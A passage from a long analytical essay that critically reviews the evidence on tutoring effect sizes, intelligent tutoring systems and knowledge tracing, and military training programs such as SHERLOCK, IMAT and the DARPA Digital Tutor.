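No later review has found an average effect close to two sigma. Cohen and the Kuliks put the average at 0.33 sigma. Only one of the 65 tutoring studies they reviewed reached two sigma, and it had just 32 students. In 2020 Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan reviewed 96 randomised studies, none of which reached two sigma, and found an average of 0.37 sigma, which would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

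Smaller estimates of the effect of tutoring existed in 1984 too. Bloom adapted his table of teaching methods from a summary by the education researcher Herbert Walberg, who had put the effect of tutoring at 0.40. Bloom kept that number but relabelled it as the effect of remedial tutoring by other pupils, and added his own students' result of 2.00 at the top. Slavin (1987), in *Mastery Learning Reconsidered*, cites an average of 0.62 for one-to-one tutoring by adults. Bloom's figure for mastery learning was 1.0, so by comparison with that average, a class of thirty taught this way would do better than pupils with a private tutor.

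The largest review, *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024), combined 265 randomised trials of human tutoring in reading and mathematics. The pooled effect was 0.42. The effect was a third to a half as large in larger American programmes that used standardised tests written by third parties. Programmes for 400 to 999 pupils had an average effect of 0.21, and those for 1,000 or more averaged 0.16.

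Several things probably contribute to the decline. Larger programmes tend to give each tutor more pupils and each pupil less tutoring, and their managers find it harder to keep sessions running as planned. They may also take in pupils who benefit less. Part of the decline could be statistical, because small trials often recruit similar pupils, and a narrow spread of scores inflates effect sizes. Kraft and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether researchers had held back disappointing results.

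They also preferred estimates of the effect of offering tutoring, which include pupils who rarely attended. Anania, by contrast, excluded children whose tutors were unreliable. Her approach better shows what good tutoring can do for those who receive it, but anyone planning a programme should expect some tutors not to turn up.

Two programmes in Chicago show how much the effect of tutoring depends on how it is delivered. Education Next describes an evaluation of private tutoring that four American school districts bought for disadvantaged pupils. The pupils averaged half an hour of tutoring a week, usually in a group, and only Chicago's scores improved, by 0.06 standard deviations. Some Chicago high schools later hired Saga Education, whose tutors trained for 100 hours before the school year and taught two students at a time for 45 minutes every day. Saga raised mathematics scores by 0.16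 to 0.37 standard deviations. According to von Hippel, this doubled or tripled students' normal yearly gain, though the problems RAND pointed out with such comparisons apply here too.

### How an intelligent tutoring system works

An intelligent tutoring system is software that keeps a model of what a learner knows and uses it to choose problems, hints and feedback. Its designers must first break the subject into knowledge components, small pieces of skill or knowledge that the software tracks separately. *Student modeling and mastery learning in a computer-based programming tutor* (1992) describes an early system, the ACT Programming Languages Tutor, built around several hundred rules for writing short programs. The tutor can solve each exercise with these rules, so it can follow a student's solution step by step.

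A computer tutor for simple algebra might ask a student to solve 3x + 5 = 20, which involves two components, removing the constant and dividing by the number in front of x. If the student types 3x = 25, the software compares this line with the lines its rules allow, such as 3x = 15, and finds no match. If the designers have also stored common mistakes, it can identify this one, which is adding 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it. It immediately marks the line as wrong and offers a hint. If the student is still stuck, the next hint is more specific, and the last one may state the step.

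The software applies mastery learning to one student and one small skill at a time. After each step, it updates its estimate of whether the student knows the component involved. It then picks a next problem that uses components the student still seems weak on, and stops setting problems on a component once its estimate is high enough.

With older teaching programs, students worked on paper and typed in only their final answer, which the program marked right or wrong. A student who typed 8.33 for the equation above would learn that the answer was wrong, but not that the division was correct and the mistake came earlier.

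### Estimating what the learner knows

Many systems make this estimate with a method called knowledge tracing. The designers give each component four numbers:

- The prior is the probability that the student already knows the component.
- The slip rate is the probability that a student who knows it gets a step wrong anyway.
- The guess rate is the probability that a student who doesn't know it gets the step right.
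- The learning rate is the probability that a student who doesn't yet know it learns it from one opportunity to practise.

Suppose the prior is 0.30, the slip rate 0.10, the guess rate 0.20 and the learning rate 0.20, and the student gets the first step right. The software begins with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If P is the current estimate:

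Revised estimate = P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

= 0.30 × 0.90 ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 = 0.66

It then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the component:

New estimate = revised estimate + (1 − revised estimate) × learning rate

= 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.73

The new estimate becomes P for the next step. Three correct answers in a row give:

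| Answer | Estimate before | After Bayes' rule | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Second correct | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Third correct | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Designers commonly treat a component as mastered once its estimate reaches 0.95, so this student would move on after three steps. For a wrong answer, the software replaces (1 − slip) with the slip rate and the guess rate with (1 − guess). A wrong first answer would lower the estimate from 0.30 to 0.24, and the student would then need three correct answers in a row to pass 0.95. A wrong answer after two correct ones would lower it from 0.94 to 0.72, and the student would then need two more correct answers.

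The number of correct answers needed depends heavily on the guess rate. A student who knows nothing will still get about half of all yes-or-no questions right. With a guess rate of 0.50 and the other numbers unchanged, it takes five correct answers in a row to pass 0.95 instead of three. A course that trains people to approve or reject things therefore needs either more test cases or questions that require students to give reasons.

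The basic method also assumes that students never forget. Three correct answers in five minutes produce the same estimate as three spread over a month, although the answers spread over a month are much better evidence of lasting knowledge. The estimates cover only the components that the designers listed, so a student can master all of them and still fail a problem that requires one they left out.

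### How much computer tutors help

In *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, VanLehn (2011) argues that the evidence does not fit researchers' earlier assumption that students learn more when a tutor interacts with them more closely. Under that assumption, a program that marks final answers should help a little, one that responds to each step should help more, and a human tutor should help most, by up to Bloom's two sigmas.

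VanLehn's review of experiments compared each kind of tutor with teaching the same content without a tutor, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013). The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* reports average effects of 0.31 for programs that mark final answers, 0.76 for programs that respond to each step, and 0.79 for human tutors. Systems that discuss the reasoning behind each step did no better than those that only respond to the step, which VanLehn calls an "interaction plateau".

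Perhaps students benefit mostly from finding out exactly where they went wrong, and can often then work out why themselves. The plateau may also reflect the tutors in these experiments. An average human tutor may not make much use of the chance to converse, and an exceptional one might do better.

James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher combined 50 controlled evaluations in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016). The median effect was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th. But students gained much more on tests developed locally for the evaluation than on standardised ones, the same pattern that Cohen and the Kuliks had found for human tutors.

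This gap may arise because locally written tests repeat the software's exercises and overstate its benefit, or because standardised tests miss real learning by including few questions on what the students studied. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. For adults learning a particular job, a better test than either would consist of realistic cases written by someone who had not seen the course.

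### About seven opportunities per component

*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, by Koedinger and colleagues, analysed more than a million observations from teaching software. After ordinary lectures and reading, students got about 65% of steps right at their first attempt, though this varied widely between students. A typical student needed about seven opportunities to practise each component to reach a reasonable standard, usually taken as 80% correct.

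The researchers' finding that students improve at similar rates applies to progress measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. At 80% correct, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are about 1.4. A typical student gained about 0.1 on this scale with each opportunity.

Students can improve at the same rate on this scale and still need very different amounts of practice. In an example from *Critique of Paper*, one student starts at 55% and needs 13 practice opportunities to reach 80%, while another starts close enough to 80% to need only three or four. A teacher would call the second student a much faster learner, although their rates are almost equal.

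How much a head start matters depends on the standard, which one can see by applying a rate of 0.1 to different starting points and targets:

| First-attempt accuracy | Opportunities to reach 80% | To reach 95% | To reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 12 | 27 | 44 |
| 65% | 8 | 23 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 18 | 35 |

The weakest starter needs four times as much practice as the strongest to reach 80% accuracy, but only about a quarter more to reach 99%. Everyone needs much more practice to reach 99% than 80%. These figures are extrapolations, because tutoring software usually stops setting problems on a component long before a student reaches 99%, and nobody knows whether students would keep learning at the same rate. If they did, a course that aimed for 95% would need about three times as much practice as one that aimed for 80%.

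For a rough estimate of the time this takes, suppose a subject has 500 components, about as many as the programming tutor, and students start at 65% and practice one component a minute. They would need about 67 hours to reach 80% and about 190 hours to reach 95%. Problems that exercise several components at once would shorten this, and forgetting would lengthen it. As with the estimate for storing chess patterns, the total is weeks of full-time study rather than years.

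Researchers still dispute the evidence for equal learning rates. Simpson and colleagues found support for equal rates in data from more than 15,000 students, but they work for Carnegie Learning, a company that sells tutoring software. Lee and Domingue found that the estimated differences between students' learning rates grew when they kept only each student's first ten practice opportunities on each skill. One possible reason is that software often stops giving students practice on a skill once they have mastered it, so the longest records come mainly from struggling students. Analysts who don't account for this could misjudge how much learners differ.

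Koedinger's team measured learning per practice opportunity, not per hour, which may explain how students could learn at equal rates while some chess players in Buenos Aires needed eight times as many hours as others to become masters. An hour of chess can contain many useful opportunities or almost none. A student may also take four times as long as a classmate over each problem and still improve by the same amount per problem. Another possible explanation is that winning at chess requires abilities that do not break down into small components.

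If the finding holds, a course can gain only so much by selecting fast learners. It can gain more by giving everyone more chances per hour to practise with immediate feedback, and by not making them practise what they already know. It can also raise people's starting level. Bloom describes a 1983 study by Fernando Leyton, who tested high school students at the start of second-year algebra and French on what they should have remembered from the first year. Some classes then spent three or four hours relearning the specific things they had missed, while others spent the time on a general review. Two weeks later, the first group was about 0.7 of a standard deviation ahead on a test of the new material.

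Seven opportunities is an average for components as these designers defined them, taught with these lessons and hints. Better explanations might raise the 65%, and better problems might raise the gain from each attempt. But students in these courses still made mistakes on about a third of steps after the explanation, which suggests that a clear explanation alone won't make most people reliable.

### From schoolchildren to adults

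Hardly any of the evidence on human tutoring comes from adults. Anania and Burke taught children, and Kraft and colleagues excluded college students and adults. Nearly three-quarters of the estimates in their full sample came from teaching younger children to read, where effects were unusually large, so the average is a poor guide to how much tutoring would help an adult learn a subject like statistics. The evidence on practice opportunities is somewhat more relevant to adults because it includes college courses.

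Adults might gain less from a tutor than children do. A motivated adult can reread a difficult page, look up an unfamiliar term and notice when something doesn't make sense, so a comparison group of adults with a good textbook might do quite well. But adults also differ more in what they already know, which makes a common lesson less efficient for them and an individual tutor, or a test of prerequisites, more useful.

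The effect of feedback and retesting seems most likely to carry over to adults, because the doctors in mastery courses gained about as much as Anania's pupils did. However, the doctors' tests also closely matched their training.

Bloom's data also suggest that aptitude matters less under good teaching. The correlation between pupils' aptitude and their final scores was about 0.60 in conventional classes and 0.25 with tutoring. Bloom acknowledged that part of the drop was statistical, since a correlation shrinks when almost everyone scores near the top. Even so, an employer who only needs people to pass a fixed standard benefits when almost everyone scores that high.

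These trials show how far a tutor can move a learner ahead of classmates who spent a similar time on the same subject. Anania's pupils, for instance, spent a few weeks on elementary probability. None of the trials compared learners with experienced practitioners, but military evaluators made that comparison when they tested two computer tutors, SHERLOCK and the Digital Tutor.

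## SHERLOCK and IMAT: military trainers said to replace years of experience

Technicians in the US Air Force's F-15 repair shops did mostly routine work. When a pilot reported a problem, a technician removed the suspect electronic unit and connected it to a test station, a large machine that sent the unit the signals it would receive in flight and measured its responses. A manual listed the tests to run. But sometimes the test station broke down, and the technician had no routine to follow and no other machine to test the station with.

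SHERLOCK, a computer program developed by the Air Force and the University of Pittsburgh in the 1980s, let technicians practise on difficult faults. Its developers claimed that 20 to 25 hours with it taught as much about these faults as four years on the job. The US Navy claimed that after two days' training with IMAT, a trainer for sonar operators, a submarine could search ten times as much ocean. Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, cite both as evidence that training can compress years of experience into much less time. The evidence is much better for SHERLOCK than for IMAT, but it also makes the four-year figure less surprising.

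### What experts knew and trainees rarely saw

The developers began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what experts know and how they decide what to do. *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* (Gott, 1995) describes how the developers observed and interviewed technicians at different levels of skill, in studies that eventually involved hundreds of airmen. They concluded that a good troubleshooter combines three kinds of knowledge: how the equipment works, how to carry out procedures such as measuring a voltage, and how to choose the next step given the time and effort it will take. A trainee who watches an expert at work sees only the procedures, and experts usually don't explain why they chose them.

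The repair shops gave trainees few chances to work out those reasons for themselves. Parker explains in *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* that the shops' first priority was to keep planes flying, so the most experienced technicians often took the hard problems. Test stations also broke down rarely and more or less at random, so nobody could arrange the problems from easy to hard.

Before building the computer tutors, the researchers tried the approach with human tutors. *Tutoring electronic troubleshooting in a simulated maintenance work environment* reports that apprentices' troubleshooting improved significantly.

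### How SHERLOCK worked

Each of SHERLOCK's 34 problems began as a real job would. The trainee saw pictures of the test station's front panels, set the controls, ran the tests in the manual and got a wrong result. The manual might then suggest a repair, but this rarely worked. The trainee then had to find the fault by reasoning.

The most useful idea for this was the signal path. In any test, one part of the station generates a signal, which travels through switches and cables to the aircraft unit and then back to a measuring device. If the test fails, the trainee can focus on the parts along that path instead of the whole of a very large machine. If the signal is still good halfway along, the fault is probably further along.

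Trainees used menus to choose a part to investigate and an action, such as taking a measurement, checking a connection or swapping a component. The designers of the first version of SHERLOCK had worked out in advance what each measurement would show, so the program did not really simulate the circuits.

A stuck trainee could ask for a hint and choose one of five levels of explicitness. The least explicit hint summarised what the trainee had done so far, and the most explicit gave detailed instructions for the next step. In between, a hint might be a question about which relays a piece of code was setting and how to test them, and the next might name the pins to measure. SHERLOCK gave unrequested advice only after certain mistakes, such as failing to turn off a dangerous voltage before pulling out a circuit card. It gave everyone the same problems in the same order, unlike tutoring systems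 that estimate what each learner knows.

A second version, SHERLOCK 2, added a detailed review after each problem. Trainees could replay their steps and see them next to a master technician's solution, with the master's reason for each action. They also diagnosed their mistakes using a list of troubleshooting principles, and the program compared their diagnosis with its own. Gott believes this review made SHERLOCK considerably more effective, but she did not test the program without it.

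### Where the four years come from

The Air Force tested the first version on 32 technicians at two bases. At the start and end, the technicians took a troubleshooting test in which they talked through how they would find a fault. Researchers paired technicians with similar initial scores and randomly chose one of each pair to use SHERLOCK. These 16 spent an average of 20 hours on it over about three weeks, while the other 16 continued their usual on-the-job training. The researchers who gave the final test did not know who had used SHERLOCK.

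The SHERLOCK group started with an average of 56 points and the other group with 53. Afterwards, the SHERLOCK group was about 20 points ahead. Its members averaged 28 months of experience but scored about as well as a separate group of skilled technicians who averaged 114 months.

Five to six months later, the SHERLOCK group still led by about 15 points. Its scores had fallen slightly. Parker reports that the decline was not statistically significant, but with only 16 people, the test could easily have missed a modest amount of forgetting.

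The trial of SHERLOCK 2, with 54 technicians at three bases, included a better test of transfer. Technicians had to find faults in the kind of equipment SHERLOCK covered and also in an unfamiliar machine that the researchers called Frankenstation. The masters in this trial averaged more than ten years of experience, and the other technicians averaged 33 months. Their average scores after the training were:

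| Test | Untutored technicians | Tutored technicians | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar equipment, first spoken problem | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Familiar equipment, second spoken problem | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Familiar equipment, written test | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| Unfamiliar equipment, spoken test | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| Unfamiliar equipment, written test | 72 | 80 | 88 |

The tutored technicians did at least as well as the masters on familiar equipment, perhaps because they had just spent hours on similar problems. The masters still did better on the unfamiliar machine, but tutoring closed three-quarters of the gap on the spoken test and half of it on the written one. The results on the unfamiliar machine are better evidence that the technicians had learned something general about troubleshooting.

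Tutored technicians took about as many steps as the untutored group, but they made more voltage measurements, which are harder to interpret, and swapped far fewer parts. Gott describes swapping parts as what technicians do when they can't think of anything more productive. The tutored group did better on every principle except safety.

Gott's effect sizes for the five tests range from 0.76 to 1.27. The largest is for the first spoken problem, where the untutored group's scores had a standard deviation of 37 points and the tutored group's only 5. Gott divided the 36-point difference between the group averages by a standard deviation that combines both groups. Dividing by the untutored group's standard deviation alone, as in Anania's tutoring experiments, gives 36 ÷ 37, or about 1.0. Given the difference in spread, some untutored technicians must already have been good at this problem, while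 nearly everyone was after SHERLOCK.

Neither trial followed anyone for four years, so turning these scores into years means comparing people with different amounts of experience. The masters had 91 months more experience than the other technicians. On the spoken test with unfamiliar equipment, they scored 36 points more than the untutored group:

36 points ÷ 91 months = about 0.4 points per month of experience

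Tutored group's lead of 27 points ÷ 0.4 = about 68 months, or 5.7 years

The same calculation for the written test gives 3.8 years. Both figures are based on a steady rate of improvement, and would be lower if technicians learn fastest in their early years. The masters may also have been better than typical technicians with ten years' service. Four years is therefore a plausible estimate, but nobody measured it directly.

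### Ten hours of practice in four years

Alan Lesgold, the psychologist who led the work at Pittsburgh, later wondered how much practice technicians normally got with broken test stations. In *It Takes a Village of Mentors* (2016), he gives his team's best estimate as perhaps 10 to 12 hours in four years.

SHERLOCK therefore gave trainees about twice as much practice on these faults in a few weeks as they would normally get in four years. If technicians learned about the faults only by repairing real ones, an hour of real repair work taught them about twice as much as an hour of SHERLOCK. They presumably learned from their other work too, so this comparison overstates how much they learned from each hour of repairs. But it gives no reason to think that SHERLOCK made people learn unusually fast per hour. SHERLOCK mainly saved the time they would have spent waiting for equipment to break.

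This makes SHERLOCK a good model for teaching people to handle rare problems, but a poor one for skills they can practise whenever they like. A chess player can already play a serious game every day, so putting the games on a computer would not save years.

In the first trial, the comparison group was untutored technicians whose regular work gave them hardly any practice on these faults. The trial shows that 20 hours of practice was much better than almost none, but an experienced colleague might have taught just as much by working through the same 34 problems with each trainee. All the trainees already knew the equipment from more than two years of work, so SHERLOCK taught one difficult skill to working technicians rather than training novices from scratch.

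### IMAT and the submarine's search area

Sonar operators have a different problem, because they need to understand how sound travels through water but cannot see it. Sound bends as it passes through water of different temperatures and pressures, so a submarine may be audible from far away at one depth and hard to hear from much closer at another. Operators who don't understand this may set up their equipment badly and miss a submarine.

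IMAT, short for Interactive Multisensor Analysis Training, makes these effects visible with three-dimensional computer graphics that change over time. *Interactive multisensor analysis training* (Wetzel-Smith, Allen and colleagues, 1995) describes it as stressing an understanding of basic concepts over memorising rules and procedures. *The Interactive Multisensor Analysis Training System* (Wetzel-Smith and Czech, 1997) describes how it presents these concepts in realistic missions, where trainees can see how sensors and the environment interact. Lack of practice was part of the motivation here too. According to Schuler and Holmes, the Navy developed a version for personal computers when it had fewer deployments and fewer encounters with other submarines to learn from.

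Fletcher and Morrison report that in a trial at sea, two days of training with a laptop version increased a submarine's effective search area by a factor of 10.5. If a submarine searches a circle around itself, the area grows with the square of the range, so this increase requires only about 3.2 times the range, which would still be a large gain from two days of training.

Fletcher and Morrison compare submarines with and without IMAT-trained operators but do not say how a veteran crew would have done, so their result does not show that IMAT replaced years of experience. They also do not give the number of crews, how the search area was measured or how long the benefit lasted. Search area depends partly on the ocean and on how the crew sets up its equipment, so one better decision, such as listening at a different depth, might account for much of the gain. The gain would still be useful to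 the Navy, but learning to make one important decision correctly is a much smaller achievement than becoming an expert sonar operator.

Classroom evidence does not fill these gaps. In *The Interactive Multisensor Analysis Training (IMAT) System*, Ellis and Parchman (1994) evaluated a revised lesson on underwater sound at a Navy school for aircrew who hunt submarines. They found few serious problems, but the course did not test many of its own performance objectives.

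### The Defense Department's workshops on accelerated learning

The US Defense Department held a workshop on accelerated learning in 2008 and a working meeting in October 2009, attended by university researchers, private companies and its own training specialists. Hoffman and colleagues drew on both meetings for their report, and several of them later developed the ideas in the book *Accelerated Expertise*.

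They acknowledge that the department hoped to get people to high proficiency sooner than the evidence behind the ten-year rule suggests is possible. But they attribute the ten years to the complexity of expert work and to the need for continuing practice on rare and difficult cases. If people spend much of the decade waiting for such cases, as the F-15 technicians did, a course can shorten it by supplying the cases sooner.

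Hoffman and colleagues also distinguish between reaching the usual standard faster and reaching a higher standard than usual, and say trainers have done both. Their examples of accelerated learning include the Army's "Think Like a Commander" course, its National Training Center, where units fight simulated battles, and the Navy's "Top Gun" school for fighter pilots. In every demonstration of the higher standard, trainers had recorded the knowledge and reasoning of the most experienced experts and turned them into practice problems.

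Hoffman and colleagues' main proposal is that trainers systematically collect hard cases in libraries and have learners work through them in much less time than it would take to encounter them over a career. They call this the compression of experience.

Teachers often introduce a complex topic with a simple version, intending to add the complications later. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that learners may keep serious misunderstandings from the simple version, which then prevent them from learning the accurate one. They draw on theories that recommend varied and realistic cases, along with experiences that help learners notice and discard a wrong model.

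People can also pick up wrong models from their work. At the time of the SHERLOCK project, Air Force courses used mastery learning, and all the technicians Lesgold's team interviewed had passed the unit on capacitors, which store electric charge. But when the researchers later asked what a capacitor does in a circuit, many said it was a fuse. This was a reasonable guess, because the technicians noticed capacitors on the job only when one burned out. Passing a unit in such a course did not mean that the technicians would remember the concept.

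Lesgold's earlier research on radiologists suggests that replacing a simple model can make people worse for a while. Some doctors in training misdiagnosed X-rays they had diagnosed correctly a year or two before, despite seeing thousands of others in between. Lesgold thinks they had learned to consider more possible causes but could not yet keep them all in mind while studying the image. He had only a few such cases, because the doctors saw the same X-rays twice by accident. But if the pattern is common, a course that stops partway to expertise could leave people less reliable on some problems than when they started.

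Hoffman and colleagues also recommend giving learners challenging cases, spacing practice over time, and not repeating the same task on successive attempts. These methods make practice harder and can lower performance during the course while improving retention or transfer. A training department that judges its courses by scores on the last day might therefore drop the methods that work best.

### Which proposals have trials behind them

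The SHERLOCK trials are good evidence that experience can be compressed, though they took place well before the workshops. They tested the hard cases, hints and feedback together, so they can't show how much the choice of cases contributed. They also didn't measure whether trainees gave up wrong beliefs about the equipment. In 2010, Hoffman and colleagues still listed the compression of experience as a concept for research.

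In their 2020 report for the Army, Neville and colleagues wrote that the field still needed methods and measures for evaluating training in complex cognitive skills. Without them, trainers who build a library of hard cases have no agreed way to measure how many years of experience it replaces. The Navy is still investing in the approach. The Navy SBIR/STTR Transition Program's *Interactive Tactical-Oceanography Training for Sonar Operators* (2025) describes a newer project on much the same subject as IMAT.

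The Navy's Digital Tutor was a more demanding test because its trainees were new recruits without the two years of experience that SHERLOCK's trainees had.

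## The DARPA Digital Tutor: sixteen weeks of training against nine years of experience

The Digital Tutor was a computer-based course that taught new US Navy recruits to run and repair the computer networks on ships. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted to turn recruits with no background in the field into experts in 16 weeks, the time the Navy already allowed for basic training in the job. In 2012, twelve graduates of the course solved twice as many network faults as twelve technicians with an average of 9.6 years of experience.

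The graduates were probably better than the technicians at fixing faults, but the technicians were a weaker comparison group than "nine years of experience" suggests. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that adults can go from novice to expert in a technical job in four months.

### Copying 24 human tutors

DARPA chose the subject after reviewing technical training across the armed forces and finding 42 areas worth investing in. The Navy trained about 2,000 network technicians a year, but its ships still sent about 5,000 problems a year to civilian experts on shore because nobody on board could solve them.

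The developers began by observing and interviewing technicians whom colleagues regarded as experts, to find out which problems and insights had taught them the most. They then looked for specialists in topics such as routers and operating systems. Since a specialist may not be a good tutor, they had candidates audition by tutoring a typical student for half an hour, and hired 24 of them.

In January 2009 these tutors began teaching a complete 16-week course to 15 recruits in Monterey, California, almost entirely one to one. Recruits often had several tutors for the same topic so they would see it from different angles. The developers recorded every session. Fletcher and Morrison report that finding the tutors and running this course took about half of the project's funding.

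An expert in each topic, usually one of the tutors who had taught it, then went through the recordings and worked with an engineer to turn them into software. The team built the course one segment at a time, tried each segment on students and revised it until it worked. Fletcher (2018), in *Adapting Learning with Digital Tutoring*, writes that the Tutor combined well-known ingredients, with no "magic sauce", and that the developers settled the proportions by trial and error.

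### A day with the Tutor

Recruits spent six hours a day with the Tutor, followed by two hours in a study hall, where a Navy instructor worked with about five of them at a time. The early study halls covered basic skills such as taking notes. At the end of each week, an expert often answered the hardest questions. Instructors were also available during the day, and the software alerted one when it couldn't handle a conversation.

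The Tutor explained an idea and then set problems that required it. Recruits worked on real networks running the same software as the Navy's ships, while the Tutor tracked what they did. The problems grew from exercises with a few steps to open-ended faults that took 30 to 40 minutes. Everyone spent about a week on each topic, whereas a mastery course lets students take as long as they need to reach a set standard. The developers tried to get each person as far as possible in that time, and those who learned quickly got harder problems or less help.

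The Tutor conversed with recruits in writing, following rules taken from the human tutors:

- Ask learners to explain their answers, whether right or wrong.
- Ask for more when an explanation is vague or incomplete.
- Rarely give the correct answer or a direct hint, and never state the learner's misconception.
- When learners are stuck, go back over what they have already shown they know, and ask why something did or did not happen.
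- If learners make a careless mistake with an idea they have mastered, let them carry on until they discover it.

One fault from the 2012 assessment shows why such questions might help. The recruits were told only that a Lieutenant Sulu was not receiving email. A bad setting on the mail server was sending messages for the ship's other computers to the wrong place. If a learner assumed that the mail program had broken, a tutor following these rules would not correct the assumption, but might ask what evidence supported it and what else could stop a message from arriving. SHERLOCK, by contrast, would eventually tell a trainee exactly what to do next.

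### Tests before the Tutor was finished

The Navy school ran the first of five assessments. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre where Fletcher and Morrison worked, ran the other four. The table shows one result from each of the first four assessments. The scales differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Date and test | Tutored group | Comparison group |
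|---|---|---|
| April 2009, written test | 15 recruits after 10 weeks, mostly with human tutors: 78 | 20 graduates of the Navy's self-paced computer course: 40 |
| Summer 2009, fixing faults in teams | 12 recruits after 16 weeks, mostly with human tutors: 121 | 12 technicians with an average of 7.2 years' experience: 89 |
| April 2010, written test | 20 recruits after 4 weeks with the Digital Tutor: 126 | 10 Navy instructors: 96 |
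| November 2010, fixing faults alone | 20 recruits after 7 weeks with the Digital Tutor: 27 | 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course: 6 |

The summer 2009 result was not statistically significant, because there were only four teams on each side. In November 2010, many of the classroom graduates scored zero on the practical problems. Among recruits who had used the Tutor, those who did well on a written test also tended to be good at fixing faults. The classroom graduates showed no such relationship, perhaps because they could not apply what they knew, or only because too many of them had scored zero for one to show up.

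### The 2012 assessment

By 2012 the Tutor covered all 16 weeks, and the Navy had extended its classroom course to 35 weeks. The final assessment compared 12 graduates of each course with 12 technicians who had served on ships for 4 to 15 years.

For two and a half days, teams of three tried to fix faults based on 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent ashore. Three examiners agreed on a score from 0 to 5 for each solution, and a 4 or 5 counted as solving the problem. The participants also took a written test, had an interview and did exercises in security and network design. The figures for harmful changes come from an earlier account of the same assessment in *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012).

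| Measure | Tutor graduates | Ship technicians | Classroom graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults attempted | 140 | 100 | 87 |
| Faults solved | 104 (74%) | 52 (52%) | 33 (38%) |
| Attempts that left a harmful change in the system | 14% | 41% | 33% |
| Unnecessary steps per attempt | 0.48 | 1.13 | 1.40 |
| Written test, out of about 350 | 272 | 132 | 164 |
| Interview, out of 5 | 2.65 | 1.93 | 2.11 |
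| Security exercise | 44.4% | 69.2% | 45.1% |

The Tutor graduates were faster, more accurate and less likely to introduce new problems. Only 1.5% of their attempts left a severe new problem, compared with 7.1% of the ship technicians' and 12.5% of the classroom graduates'. This matters a great deal to the Navy, because about a fifth of ships' requests for help concern problems that technicians introduced. The Tutor graduates were also the only ones to attempt any of the five "very hard" faults, and they solved three.

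Speed accounts for much of the Tutor graduates' lead in points. Faults that a team never reached scored zero, and over all 140 faults the graduates averaged 3.78 points and the technicians 2.00. On the faults they attempted, the technicians averaged 2.80, still about a point behind the graduates, even though they had attempted none of the hardest faults.

### What an effect size of 4.19 means

Fletcher and Morrison give the Tutor graduates' lead over the technicians in fixing faults as an effect size of 4.19, more than double Bloom's two sigma. But they calculated it from the total scores of four teams in each group:

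Difference between the groups' average totals = 132.4 − 70.0 = 62.4 points

Spread of team totals within the groups = 12.9 points

62.4 ÷ 12.9 = 4.8, or 4.19 after a standard correction for small samples

Each total combines the work of three people on up to about 35 faults, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The totals therefore don't vary much, which inflates the effect size.

In their 2012 account, Morrison and Fletcher instead expressed the lead as points per fault and divided it by the spread of scores across individual faults:

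(3.78 − 2.00) ÷ 2.09 = 0.85

Scores vary widely from fault to fault, since a team often either solves a problem or gets almost nowhere. The same performance therefore gives an effect size of 4.19 or 0.85, and neither can be compared with Bloom's figure, which was based on the spread between individual pupils. The November 2010 assessment was the only one in which people fixed faults alone. It gave an effect size of 1.86, but it compared a half-finished Tutor with a 19-week classroom course, not with experienced technicians. The count of faults solved, 104 against 52, is more informative than any of these effect sizes.

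Whether teams or faults are the unit of analysis also affects statistical significance. In their summary, Fletcher and Morrison describe the difference in harmful changes between Tutor graduates and technicians as overwhelmingly significant, but in the body of their report the overall test, based on teams, just misses significance. They seem to have kept the summary's significance levels from the 2012 analysis, which treated every attempt as a separate piece of evidence.

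The summary and the body also report different results for network design. The summary gives the Tutor graduates an advantage of 0.74 over the technicians and 1.52 over the classroom graduates, while the body gives 0.33 and 0.63, neither of them significant. The six members of each group present in a given week built one network together, so each group produced only two results, too few to show much about how the groups compared.

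### Was it a fair comparison?

On the armed forces' test of general ability, the Tutor graduates averaged about four percentile points lower than the classroom students and about one point lower than the ship technicians, so greater ability does not explain their results. But both groups of recruits averaged above the 80th percentile, so it is unclear how well the Tutor would work for less able people.

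The participants in the final assessment were not chosen at random. Fletcher wrote in 2018 that recruits had been randomly assigned to the Tutor or the classroom course, but neither of the earlier reports mentions this. Even if they were, the 12 classroom graduates in the assessment were the first in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam, and the group with nine years at sea could not have been randomly assigned that experience.

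The 12 Tutor graduates were not typical of their classes either. Morrison and Fletcher report that the 12 scored 62 points higher on the written test than 26 classmates who did not take part in the practical exercises, so their results probably exaggerate what the course achieves for an average recruit. But even those classmates outscored the technicians by 71 points and a group of Navy instructors by 47. The 12 led the technicians by 133 points, while all 38 graduates who took the test led by an average of about 91, which is still very large.

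The written test favoured the Tutor graduates. The Tutor's developer had supplied some of the questions, and about half of the test was almost identical to the one from 2009, so the developers had had three years to teach to it. Researchers and Navy staff did check every question for relevance to the job. Fletcher and Morrison accept that the technicians were probably at a disadvantage, since some had spent years specialising in one part of the field and their other knowledge may have been out of date.

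The practical problems are better evidence, but they too were harder on the technicians than their normal work. Ships send a problem ashore only when their own technicians can't solve it, so the collection left out the faults that experienced technicians fix every day. The Navy had good reason to test people on the problems it most needed solved, but a test drawn from problems that ships' technicians had failed to solve will make those technicians look weak.

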